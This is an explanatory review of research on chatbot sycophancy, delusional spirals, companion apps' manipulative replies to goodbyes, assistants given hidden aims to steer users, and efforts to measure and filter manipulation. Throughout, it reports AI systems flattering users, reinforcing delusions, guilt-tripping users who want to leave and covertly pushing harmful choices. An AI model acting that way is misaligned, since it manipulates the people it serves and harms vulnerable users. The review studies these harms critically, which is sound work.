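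1. The user voices an opinion at random in proportion to her belief. At 70% confidence, she voices that view 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which points towards the truth with probability 3/5.
3. With probability π, the chatbot gives whichever claim best supports what she just said, inventing it if necessary. Otherwise it truthfully reports one of the two pieces at random.
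4. She updates by Bayes's rule, on the assumption that she has received a random, truthful report.

She therefore gives each report a ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, the same as the friend's agreement. Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if she becomes at least 99% confident of the falsehood within 100 rounds. If she starts at 50%, this takes 12 more reports for the falsehood than against it (1.5¹² ≈ 130). The chatbot only supports whatever she said last, so its strategy does not favour the falsehood.

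They ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot (π = 0) and significantly more common at π = 0.1. At π = 1, half of all users spiralled, because the replies contained no information about the world and each user's first leaning decided the outcome. A chatbot that invented claims at random, regardless of what the user had said, caused fewer spirals at every level above zero, so agreement did harm beyond that of the false claims.

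Next, they allowed the chatbot to report only real evidence. Spirals became less common, but the rate still rose with π, and the rise was already significant at π = 0.1. Each piece of evidence misleads with probability 0.4, so at least one of the two misleads with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. When the user voices the false view, a fully sycophantic chatbot can therefore support it with a true fact 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. Once she voices that view in nearly every round, most of the true facts she hears support it. The effect is the same as when the rental assistant picked four favourable reports out of ten, even though this chatbot has nothing to sell.

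Chandra and colleagues also gave the user full knowledge of how the chatbot might behave. She initially treated every value of π as equally likely, then used the replies to infer both how sycophantic the chatbot was and what was true. Spirals became much rarer, though they stayed significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5. From 0.6 upwards the rate fell, because constant agreement was easier to recognise as sycophancy. When this informed user talked to the chatbot that could report only real evidence, spirals exceeded the baseline from π = 0.2. This chatbot misled her more often than the one that could invent evidence, probably because selected facts are harder to recognise as flattery.

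A general result about Bayesian updating limits how often the informed user can be misled. Because her model of the chatbot is correct, her chance of ever reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood is at most 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Chandra and colleagues respond that small rates matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who said that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. Still, knowing exactly how the chatbot works protects most of the simulated users.

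Real users know much less than the simulated user. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, whose chatbot conversations became news stories, both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but carried on. In other ways, the simulated user is more vulnerable than real people. She hears from nobody but the chatbot, and she starts out thinking a false idea is 50% likely to be true, while most people start out fairly sure that an outlandish idea is false. In every version of the simulation, a stronger initial belief in the truth lowered the rate of spirals. Someone who stubbornly ignored the chatbot would never spiral, so Chandra and colleagues aren't quite right to call their perfect reasoner an upper limit on how well people could resist.

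### Advice about quarrels

Many people ask chatbots questions that facts alone can't settle, such as whether they treated a friend badly. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared how often 11 models and human advisers endorsed what someone had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the human advisers did so 39% of the time, and the models' average rate was 48% higher (this seems to mean 48 percentage points, because the chart labels each model with its distance from the human figure). On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

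These rates are less reliable than they look. They count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which left a median of 885 of the 3,027 advice requests per model. According to an earlier preprint under the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), the models had to answer the Reddit posts with one of two verdicts. Random answers would have sided with the poster half the time, so the 51% could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 on models that newer ones have since replaced, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7.

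In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model was instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. Those it agreed with rated themselves 25% more in the right, about one point on a seven-point scale, and were 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model 8% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

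In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel, and the effects on their judgement were larger. In draft messages to the other person, 50% apologised or admitted fault after an agreeing reply, compared with 75% after a disagreeing one. Their judgement did not differ significantly according to whether the reply was warm or machine-like, or whether they believed a person or an AI had written it.

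All three experiments compare approval with disapproval, so some of the gap may come from critical replies making people contrite. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral group because people often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included one in an experiment with 1,099 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time*. A single conversation with a sycophantic AI did not lead participants to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, so both results can be right, but the harm from agreement alone may be smaller than the *Science* figures suggest.

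Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks, during which those in the AI groups discussed personal matters with their chatbot every other day. Compared with the neutral group, users of the sycophantic AI ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent no less time with other people, but their preference for asking friends and family over the AI shrank by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. In a separate study, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging AIs, and 54.6% wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the other participants to say that it understood them best.

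These effects are small, but they concern the people best placed to break the loop. A friend who hears the same story and disagrees is an independent source, which the simulated user lacked.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

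The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback and memory, and fresher data. In this kind of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to write replies that score well. One change added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also found that memory of past chats sometimes made the sycophancy worse.

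OpenAI had several chances to catch the update's sycophancy before release. The update generally did well on standard tests of mathematics, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on emotional reliance. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Only some expert testers objected, saying its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI chose the trial results over their impressions and released the update, which it now calls the wrong decision.

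The trial could hardly have revealed the problem, because it measured user approval, which the update had made the model better at winning. The safety tests couldn't have revealed it either, because the problem didn't involve a malicious user. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring the old version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics are good.

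This account comes from the company that made the mistake. The company presents its explanation only as an early assessment and gives no figures for how much each change contributed. In a shorter statement a few days earlier, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog, it had blamed the mistake simply on paying too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Reported delusions

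Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. According to press reports that Chandra and colleagues cite, within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, has documented almost 300 cases of this general kind, and journalists have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths.

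Cases like these would exist even if chatbots had no effect on anyone's sanity. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and two in every 10,000 people develop psychosis in a given year. Then 100,000 users would become psychotic that year even if the chatbot played no part, and many of them would have discussed their ideas with it. Illness could also cause the heavy use, because someone who is becoming ill may start spending hours asking the chatbot about past lives.

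Doctors' case reports show how hard it is to separate the causes of delusions. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, which had suggested in some replies that she had supernatural powers. The messages began three months before she reached hospital, which is consistent with the chatbot having contributed, but she also arrived with a fever and had not slept for a week. The title of Shah and Morrin (2026), *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, attributes the psychosis to a substance. A chatbot can still harm someone whose illness it did not cause, and the one in this case appeared to reinforce the man's delusions and contradict medical advice.

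A 2026 review, *Characterizing the spiral*, concludes that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion. Chatbots may have triggered the illness, worsened it or only supplied its subject matter. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with the chatbot's sycophancy and invented claims. They call this mechanism provisional, which seems right. It is plausible, and the simulation shows that it could work, but nobody has yet compared rates of illness between similar people who used more and less agreeable chatbots.

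*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the largest collection of transcripts, draws on logs from 19 people who came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them. The logs show what the chatbots wrote to people in distress, but not how common such conversations are or how the same people would have fared without them.

### How newer models respond

Sycophancy was a known problem well before the GPT-4o update. According to Batista and Griffiths, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that assistants changed their answers when users disagreed. Newer models do better on some measures. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people who had experienced delusions, and had each model write its own reply wherever the original chatbot had answered. Another model then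 scored the replies for 16 behaviours.

In the original conversations, mostly with GPT-4o, the rate of sycophantic behaviours was 62% and the rate of delusional ones, such as endorsing a false belief, was 86%. The researchers had picked these passages because they were harmful, so almost any new reply would look better. On a second run, GPT-4o's rates were 36% and 50%. GPT-5.4's rates were about 21% and 16%, a real improvement over that second run. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of sycophancy among the new replies, at 38%.

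The lowest rate, 10%, belonged to Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, but it scored only 5% for discouraging self-harm and violence, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4. A model that avoids flattery can therefore still respond badly to someone in danger. When Moore and colleagues put 350 earlier messages in front of a conversation, the rate at which models failed to discourage a suicidal user from self-harm rose from 30% to 41%, but they found no clear effect of length on sycophancy. The scoring model's accuracy against human labels was only 78%, so small differences between models mean little.

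For more recent models, the available scores come from the companies that develop them. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports an automated audit by Anthropic that scored models from 1 (least sycophantic) to 10 (most sycophantic). Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 1.60, and its predecessor, Opus 5, averaged 1.77. Anthropic ran about 4,000 investigations per model. Its definition of sycophancy covers unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition, and what counts as excessive depends on whether the user deserved it.

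### When encouragement is right

Much encouragement is deserved, and some of it is kind. An assistant that never agreed would be no help to people who are right. Someone starting a first novel may need to hear that the idea is worth pursuing, and Batista and Griffiths accept that going along with the user's view is often correct in creative work.

Suppose two women write to an assistant, "I've decided to cut off contact with my sister. Everyone says I'm overreacting." Both get the reply "You know your own life best. That took courage, and I'm behind you." The first woman's sister has stolen from her for years, and relatives who want to avoid conflict keep telling her to forgive. The reply supports a sound but difficult decision. The second woman has barely slept for a week and has come to believe that her sister is poisoning her food. Her sister is trying to get her to a doctor, and the reply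 encourages her to cut off the person most likely to help her.

A filter that reads only the conversation must treat the two women alike, as it did Ann and Beth. The assistant could do better by asking, before it takes a side, what the sister has done. It could ask warmly, since in Cheng and colleagues' experiments endorsement changed people's judgement and a friendly tone made no difference. But the first woman has heard nothing but doubt from her family and may take the question as more of it. The second woman may leave out the poison and answer that her sister keeps interfering in her life, which the first woman might also have said.

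## Emotional pressure

An assistant can make someone's view feel right by agreeing with her. A speaker can also make a choice feel bad without changing what she believes about it. Suppose a woman is chatting with a companion app, a chatbot designed to act as a friend or partner. Sleep is worth 5 to her and another half-hour of chat is worth 3, so she says goodnight. The chatbot replies, "Are you leaving already? I'll miss you." If the thought of hurting it makes leaving feel worse by 3, leaving is now worth only 2 to her, and she stays even though she has learned nothing new about sleep or the chat.

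Fear makes a risk feel larger than the facts warrant, as the plane crashes did for the uninformed rental customers. Urgency, created by a line such as "someone else is looking at this car", leaves a customer no time to compare prices. Neediness gives the listener a responsibility she never agreed to, and affection can make a refusal feel ungrateful.

People say things like "I'll miss you" and "Are you leaving already?" to each other every day, and rules against threats, insults or dangerous instructions don't cover them. A rule against false statements might block "I'll miss you" on the ground that software doesn't miss anyone, but it wouldn't apply to "Are you leaving already?" because that question makes no claim to check.

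### How companion apps reply to a goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 23% of sampled conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with two newer companions. The rate passed 50% in the longest conversations. A farewell clearly signals that someone is about to leave, and most of the companies behind these apps earn more if the user stays.

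The researchers then tested the six most-downloaded companion apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these farewells from each app. Two of the researchers read them all and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics, with an agreement score of at least 0.91 for every app, where 1 is perfect.

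PolyBuzz used at least one of the tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The average for these five apps is 37.4%, though the paper's abstract gives 43%, which doesn't match these figures. The sixth app, Flourish, never used any of the tactics. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer (21%), pressed the user to answer a question (20%), hinted at something the user would miss (16%), described holding the user back (13%) or ignored the goodbye (3%). Some replies used more than one tactic.

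The researchers developed their categories from the same replies they then classified, so outsiders might agree less often on the classifications. On three of the apps they talked to popular characters, and whoever wrote those characters may have made some of them possessive on purpose. Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing and operates as a public benefit corporation, used none of these tactics, which shows that a companion app can let people leave without pressuring them. The business model may not explain the difference, because Chai carries advertising and still had the lowest rate of the other five apps. The researchers also don't know whether developers instructed the chatbots to behave this way or whether the behaviour emerged from training without such instructions.

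### Staying longer without enjoying it

To test whether these replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot built for the study. Participants then had to choose and send a farewell, and the chatbot gave one of six fixed replies, five from the apps and one neutral. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange from an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

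| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards (seconds) | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm (in words) | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

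All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline figure is that manipulative farewells increase engagement up to 14 times. That ratio is large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost no further messages. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds on average. The study also told participants to say goodbye, so they probably had less reason to go than people who decide to leave on their own.

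The researchers used participants' ratings of their own feelings to examine why they stayed. Curiosity explained why people stayed to hear one more thing, and anger explained some of the additional messages. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the extra engagement. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had kept writing. In about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person was polite about it. One participant, whom the chatbot had just "grabbed" by the arm, suggested talking again after eight that evening.

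Pressure can also backfire. The reply in which the chatbot claimed to need the user raised people's intention to quit by 24 points, and the one in which it grabbed her raised that intention by 28. Some participants complained on Reddit, where one wrote that the chatbot had suddenly turned possessive and clingy. A company that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to drop such lines.

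The promise of one more thing held people longest, and they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but it didn't raise their intention to quit. Customers' annoyance would therefore push companies away from clumsy pressure and towards the more effective kind. Even for clumsy pressure, the evidence shows only what people say they would do. Someone who reads a single exchange with an imaginary app has nothing to lose by saying she would quit, unlike someone who has confided in her companion every night for a year.

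### Assistants with a hidden aim

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied choices that could matter more than losing a minute or two at the end of a chat. They randomly assigned 233 people to scenarios about either purchases or personal problems. The purchases were a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and clothes from an online shop, and the problems were low self-esteem, a quarrel with a close friend and criticism at work. Each scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones. For example, one harmful purchase was cheap at first but tied the buyer to a subscription that would exceed the budget, and one harmful response to a personal problem was to blame oneself.

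Participants rated all four options on a ten-point scale, discussed them with an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again. The assistant was GPT-4o with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral set told it to help the participant. The second set gave it a hidden aim of steering the participant to a particular harmful option, with 100 points for that option, 50 for either of the other harmful ones and none for the good one. The third set gave it the same aim and a list of manipulation tactics from the psychological literature. All three versions of the assistant had the participant's personality test scores. The table shows the share of cases in which participants changed their preferred option.

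| Assistant | To a harmful option: purchases | To a harmful option: personal problems | To the good option: purchases | To the good option: personal problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden aim | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3% for the neutral assistant, but the effect size that the paper reports fits the lower figure.)

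These are large effects for one conversation, but emotional pressure probably explains only part of them. Sabour and colleagues sorted the replies of the assistant that had the list by tactic. The most common tactic was making the user feel good, at 30% of replies about purchases and 46% of those about personal problems. Guilt trips and urgency together made up only about 5% in each. Many of the other replies changed the subject or justified the harmful option, and a few contained invented information. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all the tactics used by an assistant with a hidden aim. The list of tactics didn't make the assistant noticeably more effective, so a company wouldn't need expertise in psychology to get this result.

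The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody lost money or a friend by choosing badly. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The effect was no smaller when the chatbot appeared to come from a bank with a disclosed interest in the choice. So chatbots seem able to steer financial decisions in more than one set of scenarios, and they may not even have to hide the aim.

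Few of the people whom GPT-4o misled seem to have noticed. In the group whose assistant had a hidden aim but no list, nearly nine in ten described it as helpful. In that group, 13% of those choosing purchases and 8% of those discussing personal problems mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In the group whose assistant also had the list, the figures were 29% and 10%. The researchers didn't ask about motives directly, so other participants may have been suspicious without saying so.

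### Pressure that passes for help

In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about dark patterns, a term from web design for features that steer users into doing things they otherwise wouldn't. Participants read 11 short scenarios, each with one neutral chatbot reply and one containing a dark pattern, and said whether either reply felt manipulative.

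Only 17 of the 34 recognised excessive flattery, and 19 recognised padding, in which the chatbot prolongs a conversation with long answers or unnecessary questions. Thirty-one recognised simulated intimacy, but that scenario was blatant. A chatbot playing a Disney princess became sexually explicit with a 14-year-old, so the figure is weak evidence of whether people would notice a companion chatbot that was only slightly too affectionate.

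Participants often missed a tactic because it looked like good service. They expected an assistant to be nice, so they took compliments as politeness. In one scenario a chatbot warmly praised a user for stopping medication, and one participant called the reply "heart-warming". Others missed tactics because they were concentrating on the task or trusted the chatbot more than their own judgement. Participants who rated their knowledge of AI highly were not clearly better at spotting tactics. Some people who did recognise a tactic accepted it anyway because they found it comforting or convenient.

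The sample is small and young, with many computing students, and none of the scenarios involved a guilt trip or a false deadline. But participants could recognize manipulation more easily than they would at home, because they had a neutral reply to compare with and an interviewer asking about manipulation. Half of them still missed the flattery, so a typical user probably misses more. Shi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result on websites, where subtle design tricks more than doubled sign-ups for a dubious service and often went unnoticed, while aggressive ones caused a backlash.

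### The hundredth goodbye

How hard it is to refuse a plea depends on a person's life outside the chat. The woman who wanted to go to bed might shrug off "I'll miss you" if she has friends to see tomorrow. If nobody else has spoken to her all week, she has more to lose if the chatbot seems upset. A teenager may have little experience of people who use affection to get their way. Someone in a crisis may believe she can't get through the night alone.

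There is little direct evidence on these differences. De Freitas and colleagues leave adolescents to future research. Sabour and colleagues excluded anyone who reported a mental or physical health condition, which was right but left out many of the people one would worry about most. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem tended to make more harmful purchasing choices, though self-esteem was one of many traits examined.

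The length of the relationship should matter too, at least for guilt. De Freitas and colleagues found that the promise of one more thing worked equally well after a 5-minute chat and a 15-minute one. But a stranger can arouse curiosity at once, whereas people mostly feel guilty towards those they are close to. Fifteen minutes with a new chatbot is therefore a poor test of guilt, and the finding that guilt kept nobody talking may not apply to established users, many of whom are very attached. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports De Freitas's earlier finding that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions.

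Repetition could turn a tiny effect into a serious one. Suppose a man sees his friends on half of all evenings, and his companion starts telling him every evening how lonely it will be without him. If each plea lowers his chance of going out by half a percentage point for that evening only, he will still go out about 50 times in 100 evenings. If each plea lowers it by that much permanently, he will go out about 25 times, and after the hundredth plea he will not go out at all. An experiment on a single plea would need over 150,000 people in each group to detect a half-point difference reliably, and it still couldn't distinguish the temporary effect from the lasting one.

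The effect might also wear off. A user who has stayed for "one more thing" on ten evenings and heard only trivial remarks will presumably stop staying. In Kalla's field experiment, eight weeks of covert argument hardly changed people's political views. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* is sceptical that an AI could manipulate people reliably, but calls for more research on dependence and long-term influence from companions. Guilt may fade more slowly than curiosity, because a person who always gives in never finds out that leaving would have done no harm.

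"I'll miss you" can be kind when a chatbot writes it once to a user who is going into hospital, and coercive when it has written it a hundred times, whenever the user mentioned his friends. A filter that checks only the latest message can't distinguish these cases. A filter that keeps the whole history can count the repetitions, but the count alone doesn't show coercion, because another user may have asked for exactly those words every night and sleep better because of them.

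### Banning phrases and tactics

If a company banned the phrases that researchers have recorded, its filter would miss emotional pressure worded differently and could block harmless messages. It would catch "Please don't leave, I need you!" but not "It gets so quiet here when you go." If the list included "before you go", the filter would also block "Before you go, remember to save your work."

Banning tactics would work better, since the two authors agreed so closely that a classifier could probably learn to recognise them. If the company started with the two that most made people want to quit, neediness and restraint, it would catch at most 34% of the manipulative replies from the six apps and miss the promise of one more thing. A ban on all six tactics, applied only to replies to a goodbye, seems worth having. It would catch nearly everything the researchers found and block little legitimate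 speech, because a companion app can still answer "I'm going to bed" with "Take care."

The same ban is much harder to defend when it covers a whole conversation. Someone who describes chest pain needs to be told to call an ambulance now, and that message is urgent and frightening. A father who asks whether it was a big deal to drive drunk with his children in the car should feel guilty when he reads the answer. A novelist may want help with a scene in which a kidnapper grabs his victim by the arm.

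A general ban would also achieve less. Without guilt trips and urgency, the assistant with the list of tactics would have lost about one reply in twenty, and it could still have made users feel good, which no company would forbid. Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of manipulative cues didn't consistently predict changes in belief or behaviour, which is another reason to expect little from removing them.

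Even the narrow ban needs an exception. Suppose a user writes late at night that she is tired, thanks the chatbot for everything and says goodbye. The chatbot should let her go if she is going to sleep, but if she is thinking of suicide, it should ask whether she is safe and try to keep her talking, which would count under the ban as pressing her to respond. The company could let the chatbot ask one direct question about the user's safety whenever a goodbye is ambiguous, which would take a tired user only a few seconds to answer.

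## Measuring what messages do to listeners

A company that lets its chatbot ask a departing user whether she is safe will want to know how the question affects users. It can't find out by watching one user. If she keeps talking for another ten minutes, she might have done so anyway, and if she leaves at once, she might have stayed longer after a plain "Take care." As with the limit on influence, the company has to compare her conversation with one she didn't have.

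Let Y₁ be a listener's state after the message and Y₀ her state at the same moment without it. The message's effect on her is Y₁ − Y₀, but researchers can observe only one of the two. They therefore choose at random who receives the message, which makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, such as mood, loneliness and earlier opinions. The average of Y₁ in the group that received the message minus the average of Y₀ in the group that didn't estimates the average effect, but not the effect on any one person.

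As with the slider, a person's own earlier rating can't replace Y₀, since people also change their answers after thinking for longer or noticing they misread the question. A control group goes through the same changes, so comparing the two groups cancels them out.

### How many people a trial needs

People's ratings vary so much that small effects take large groups to detect. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of σ, and researchers want to detect a shift of δ points. Each group needs about

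n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

people. The 1.96 keeps the risk of announcing an effect that isn't there at 5%. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting one that is, which statisticians call 80% power. On a 100-point scale with σ = 25 and δ = 3,

n = 2 × 625 × 7.84 / 9 ≈ 1,089,

or about 1,100 people per group. Three points is roughly the advantage that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found for a conversation over a 200-word message. Because δ is squared, a 1-point shift would take nine times as many people. Asking for a rating beforehand helps. If first and last ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first one cuts the number needed by about half.

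The average can hide large shifts in a few people, as in the rental example. Suppose a message moves one person in ten by 30 points and has no effect on the rest, for an average shift of 3 points. If a short quiz could identify the susceptible people in advance, researchers could test them separately with only about a dozen in each group, because the shift to detect would be ten times as large. But it is hard to know which questions would identify them.

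### A check on one user

A filter in a live chat has to judge a message's effect from one user in a few seconds. Suppose ratings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 25, and average 50 without a certain message and 53 with it. A user receives the message and gives a rating of 78. That rating is only 1.14 times as likely with the message as without it, so it is hardly any evidence that the message changed her rating. Someone guessing from people's ratings whether they had received the message would be right about 52% of the time. Even if the message raised the average by 30 points, more than a quarter of the guesses would be wrong.

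The filter could instead predict a user's reaction from the conversation. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models do this. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conditions, the chatbot had a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Four models then predicted the second rating from the first rating and the transcript.

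The predictions correlated with the actual shifts at about 0.4, well above chance. But they missed by 14 to 17 points on average, and the average shift was only about 16 points. A program that always predicted "no change" would therefore have done nearly as well as the best model and slightly better than the worst. Adding the participant's personality scores and demographic details made little difference.

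A working filter would have a harder task than the models in the study, which were given each person's starting point and the whole conversation. The starting point limits how far a person can move in either direction, and some people presumably announced during the conversation that they had changed their minds. A filter has to classify a message before the user has reacted to it. Newer models may predict better, but much of the variation between people is unrelated to the text.

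### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

If effects are hard to observe, a company might count manipulative cues instead. Akbulut and colleagues measured both the effects and the cues in nine experiments with Gemini 3 Pro, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The experiments had 10,101 participants in total.

In the policy experiments, participants considered a proposal such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the US, between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. Everyone gave a rating from 0 to 100, received information and then gave a second rating. The researchers had assigned people at random to one of three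 sources:

- **Cards:** written arguments that favoured one side, with no AI.
- **Hidden goal:** a chat of at least five rounds with a model whose instructions gave it a side to promote but told it not to deceive or invent facts.
- **Told to manipulate:** the same kind of chat, but with instructions to use specific manipulative cues.

The researchers counted a belief as changed if the participant crossed the midpoint towards the promoted side. If she already leaned that way, they counted her belief as stronger when she moved at least half of the remaining distance. They also recorded whether participants signed a petition, asked to see an adviser, or gave up part of a bonus to support a campaign, back their investment strategy or try the supplement. The petitions, campaigns and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards. The percentages in the table were calculated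 from the published counts.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: stronger belief | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: stronger belief | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
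| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: stronger belief | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In policy, both versions of the AI had larger effects than the cards on every measure except donations, where the difference was not statistically significant. In finance, both had larger effects on every measure except requests for an adviser. The effects on money are more impressive because people thought they were risking a real bonus.

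In the policy experiments, a second model checked every reply for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear and attempts to make people doubt those around them. It found at least one cue in 8.8% of replies from the model with only a hidden goal, and in 30.3% of replies from the model with instructions to manipulate. If replies with cues were distributed at random, about 37% of people in the first group and 84% in the second would have seen at least one cue in five replies. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes.

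The two AI conditions did differ significantly on three of the other eight outcomes. In finance, the model told to manipulate strengthened existing preferences in more people than the model with only a hidden goal. In health, it also strengthened preferences in more people, and the share of people whose preferences changed was 14 percentage points higher. The model with only a hidden goal was less effective than even the cards at strengthening health preferences. Participants found the AI more repetitive and less knowledgeable in the health experiments, possibly because its safeguards on medical topics kept it close to its instructions. The health cards also looked like reviews from other users, which may have made them unusually persuasive.

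The effects in policy may have differed even though the difference wasn't significant. The counts are consistent with the instruction to manipulate changing the share of people who switched sides by anything from a loss of 2 or 3 points to a gain of nearly 10. Before rounding, the model with that instruction was ahead in all 12 rows of the table, sometimes by less than a point. The rows aren't independent, since the same people contributed to several, but a small extra effect seems more likely than none. It could come from the cues or from the freedom to deceive, since the other model was instructed not to deceive.

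### Which cues went with a change of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also looked at individual cues. People were less likely to move towards the model's side in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely to change their beliefs where it blamed an out-group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. These are exploratory correlations, with no correction for the number of tests, so some may be due to chance. They also don't show whether the cues caused the differences. For example, a model might appeal to guilt only after its arguments have failed, and then guilt would be correlated with failure even if it helped a little.

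The counts are also uncertain. The judging model agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human labels on only 57% of difficult ones. When experts labelled a small sample of the difficult cases, their agreement with the judging model was 0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and their agreement with lay people was slightly below zero. Errors like these would make even a strong link between cues and effects harder to detect.

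Other studies, however, have also found only a weak link between the content of messages and their effect on listeners. Shen and colleagues scored their conversations with nine measures taken from earlier work on detecting manipulation and unethical persuasion. Eight had almost no correlation with the size of people's belief shifts. The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of only 0.14. Part of the reason is that the study had no control group, so the raw shifts include changes that would have happened without the conversations. In Sabour and colleagues' study, giving the assistant a list of tactics also made little difference.

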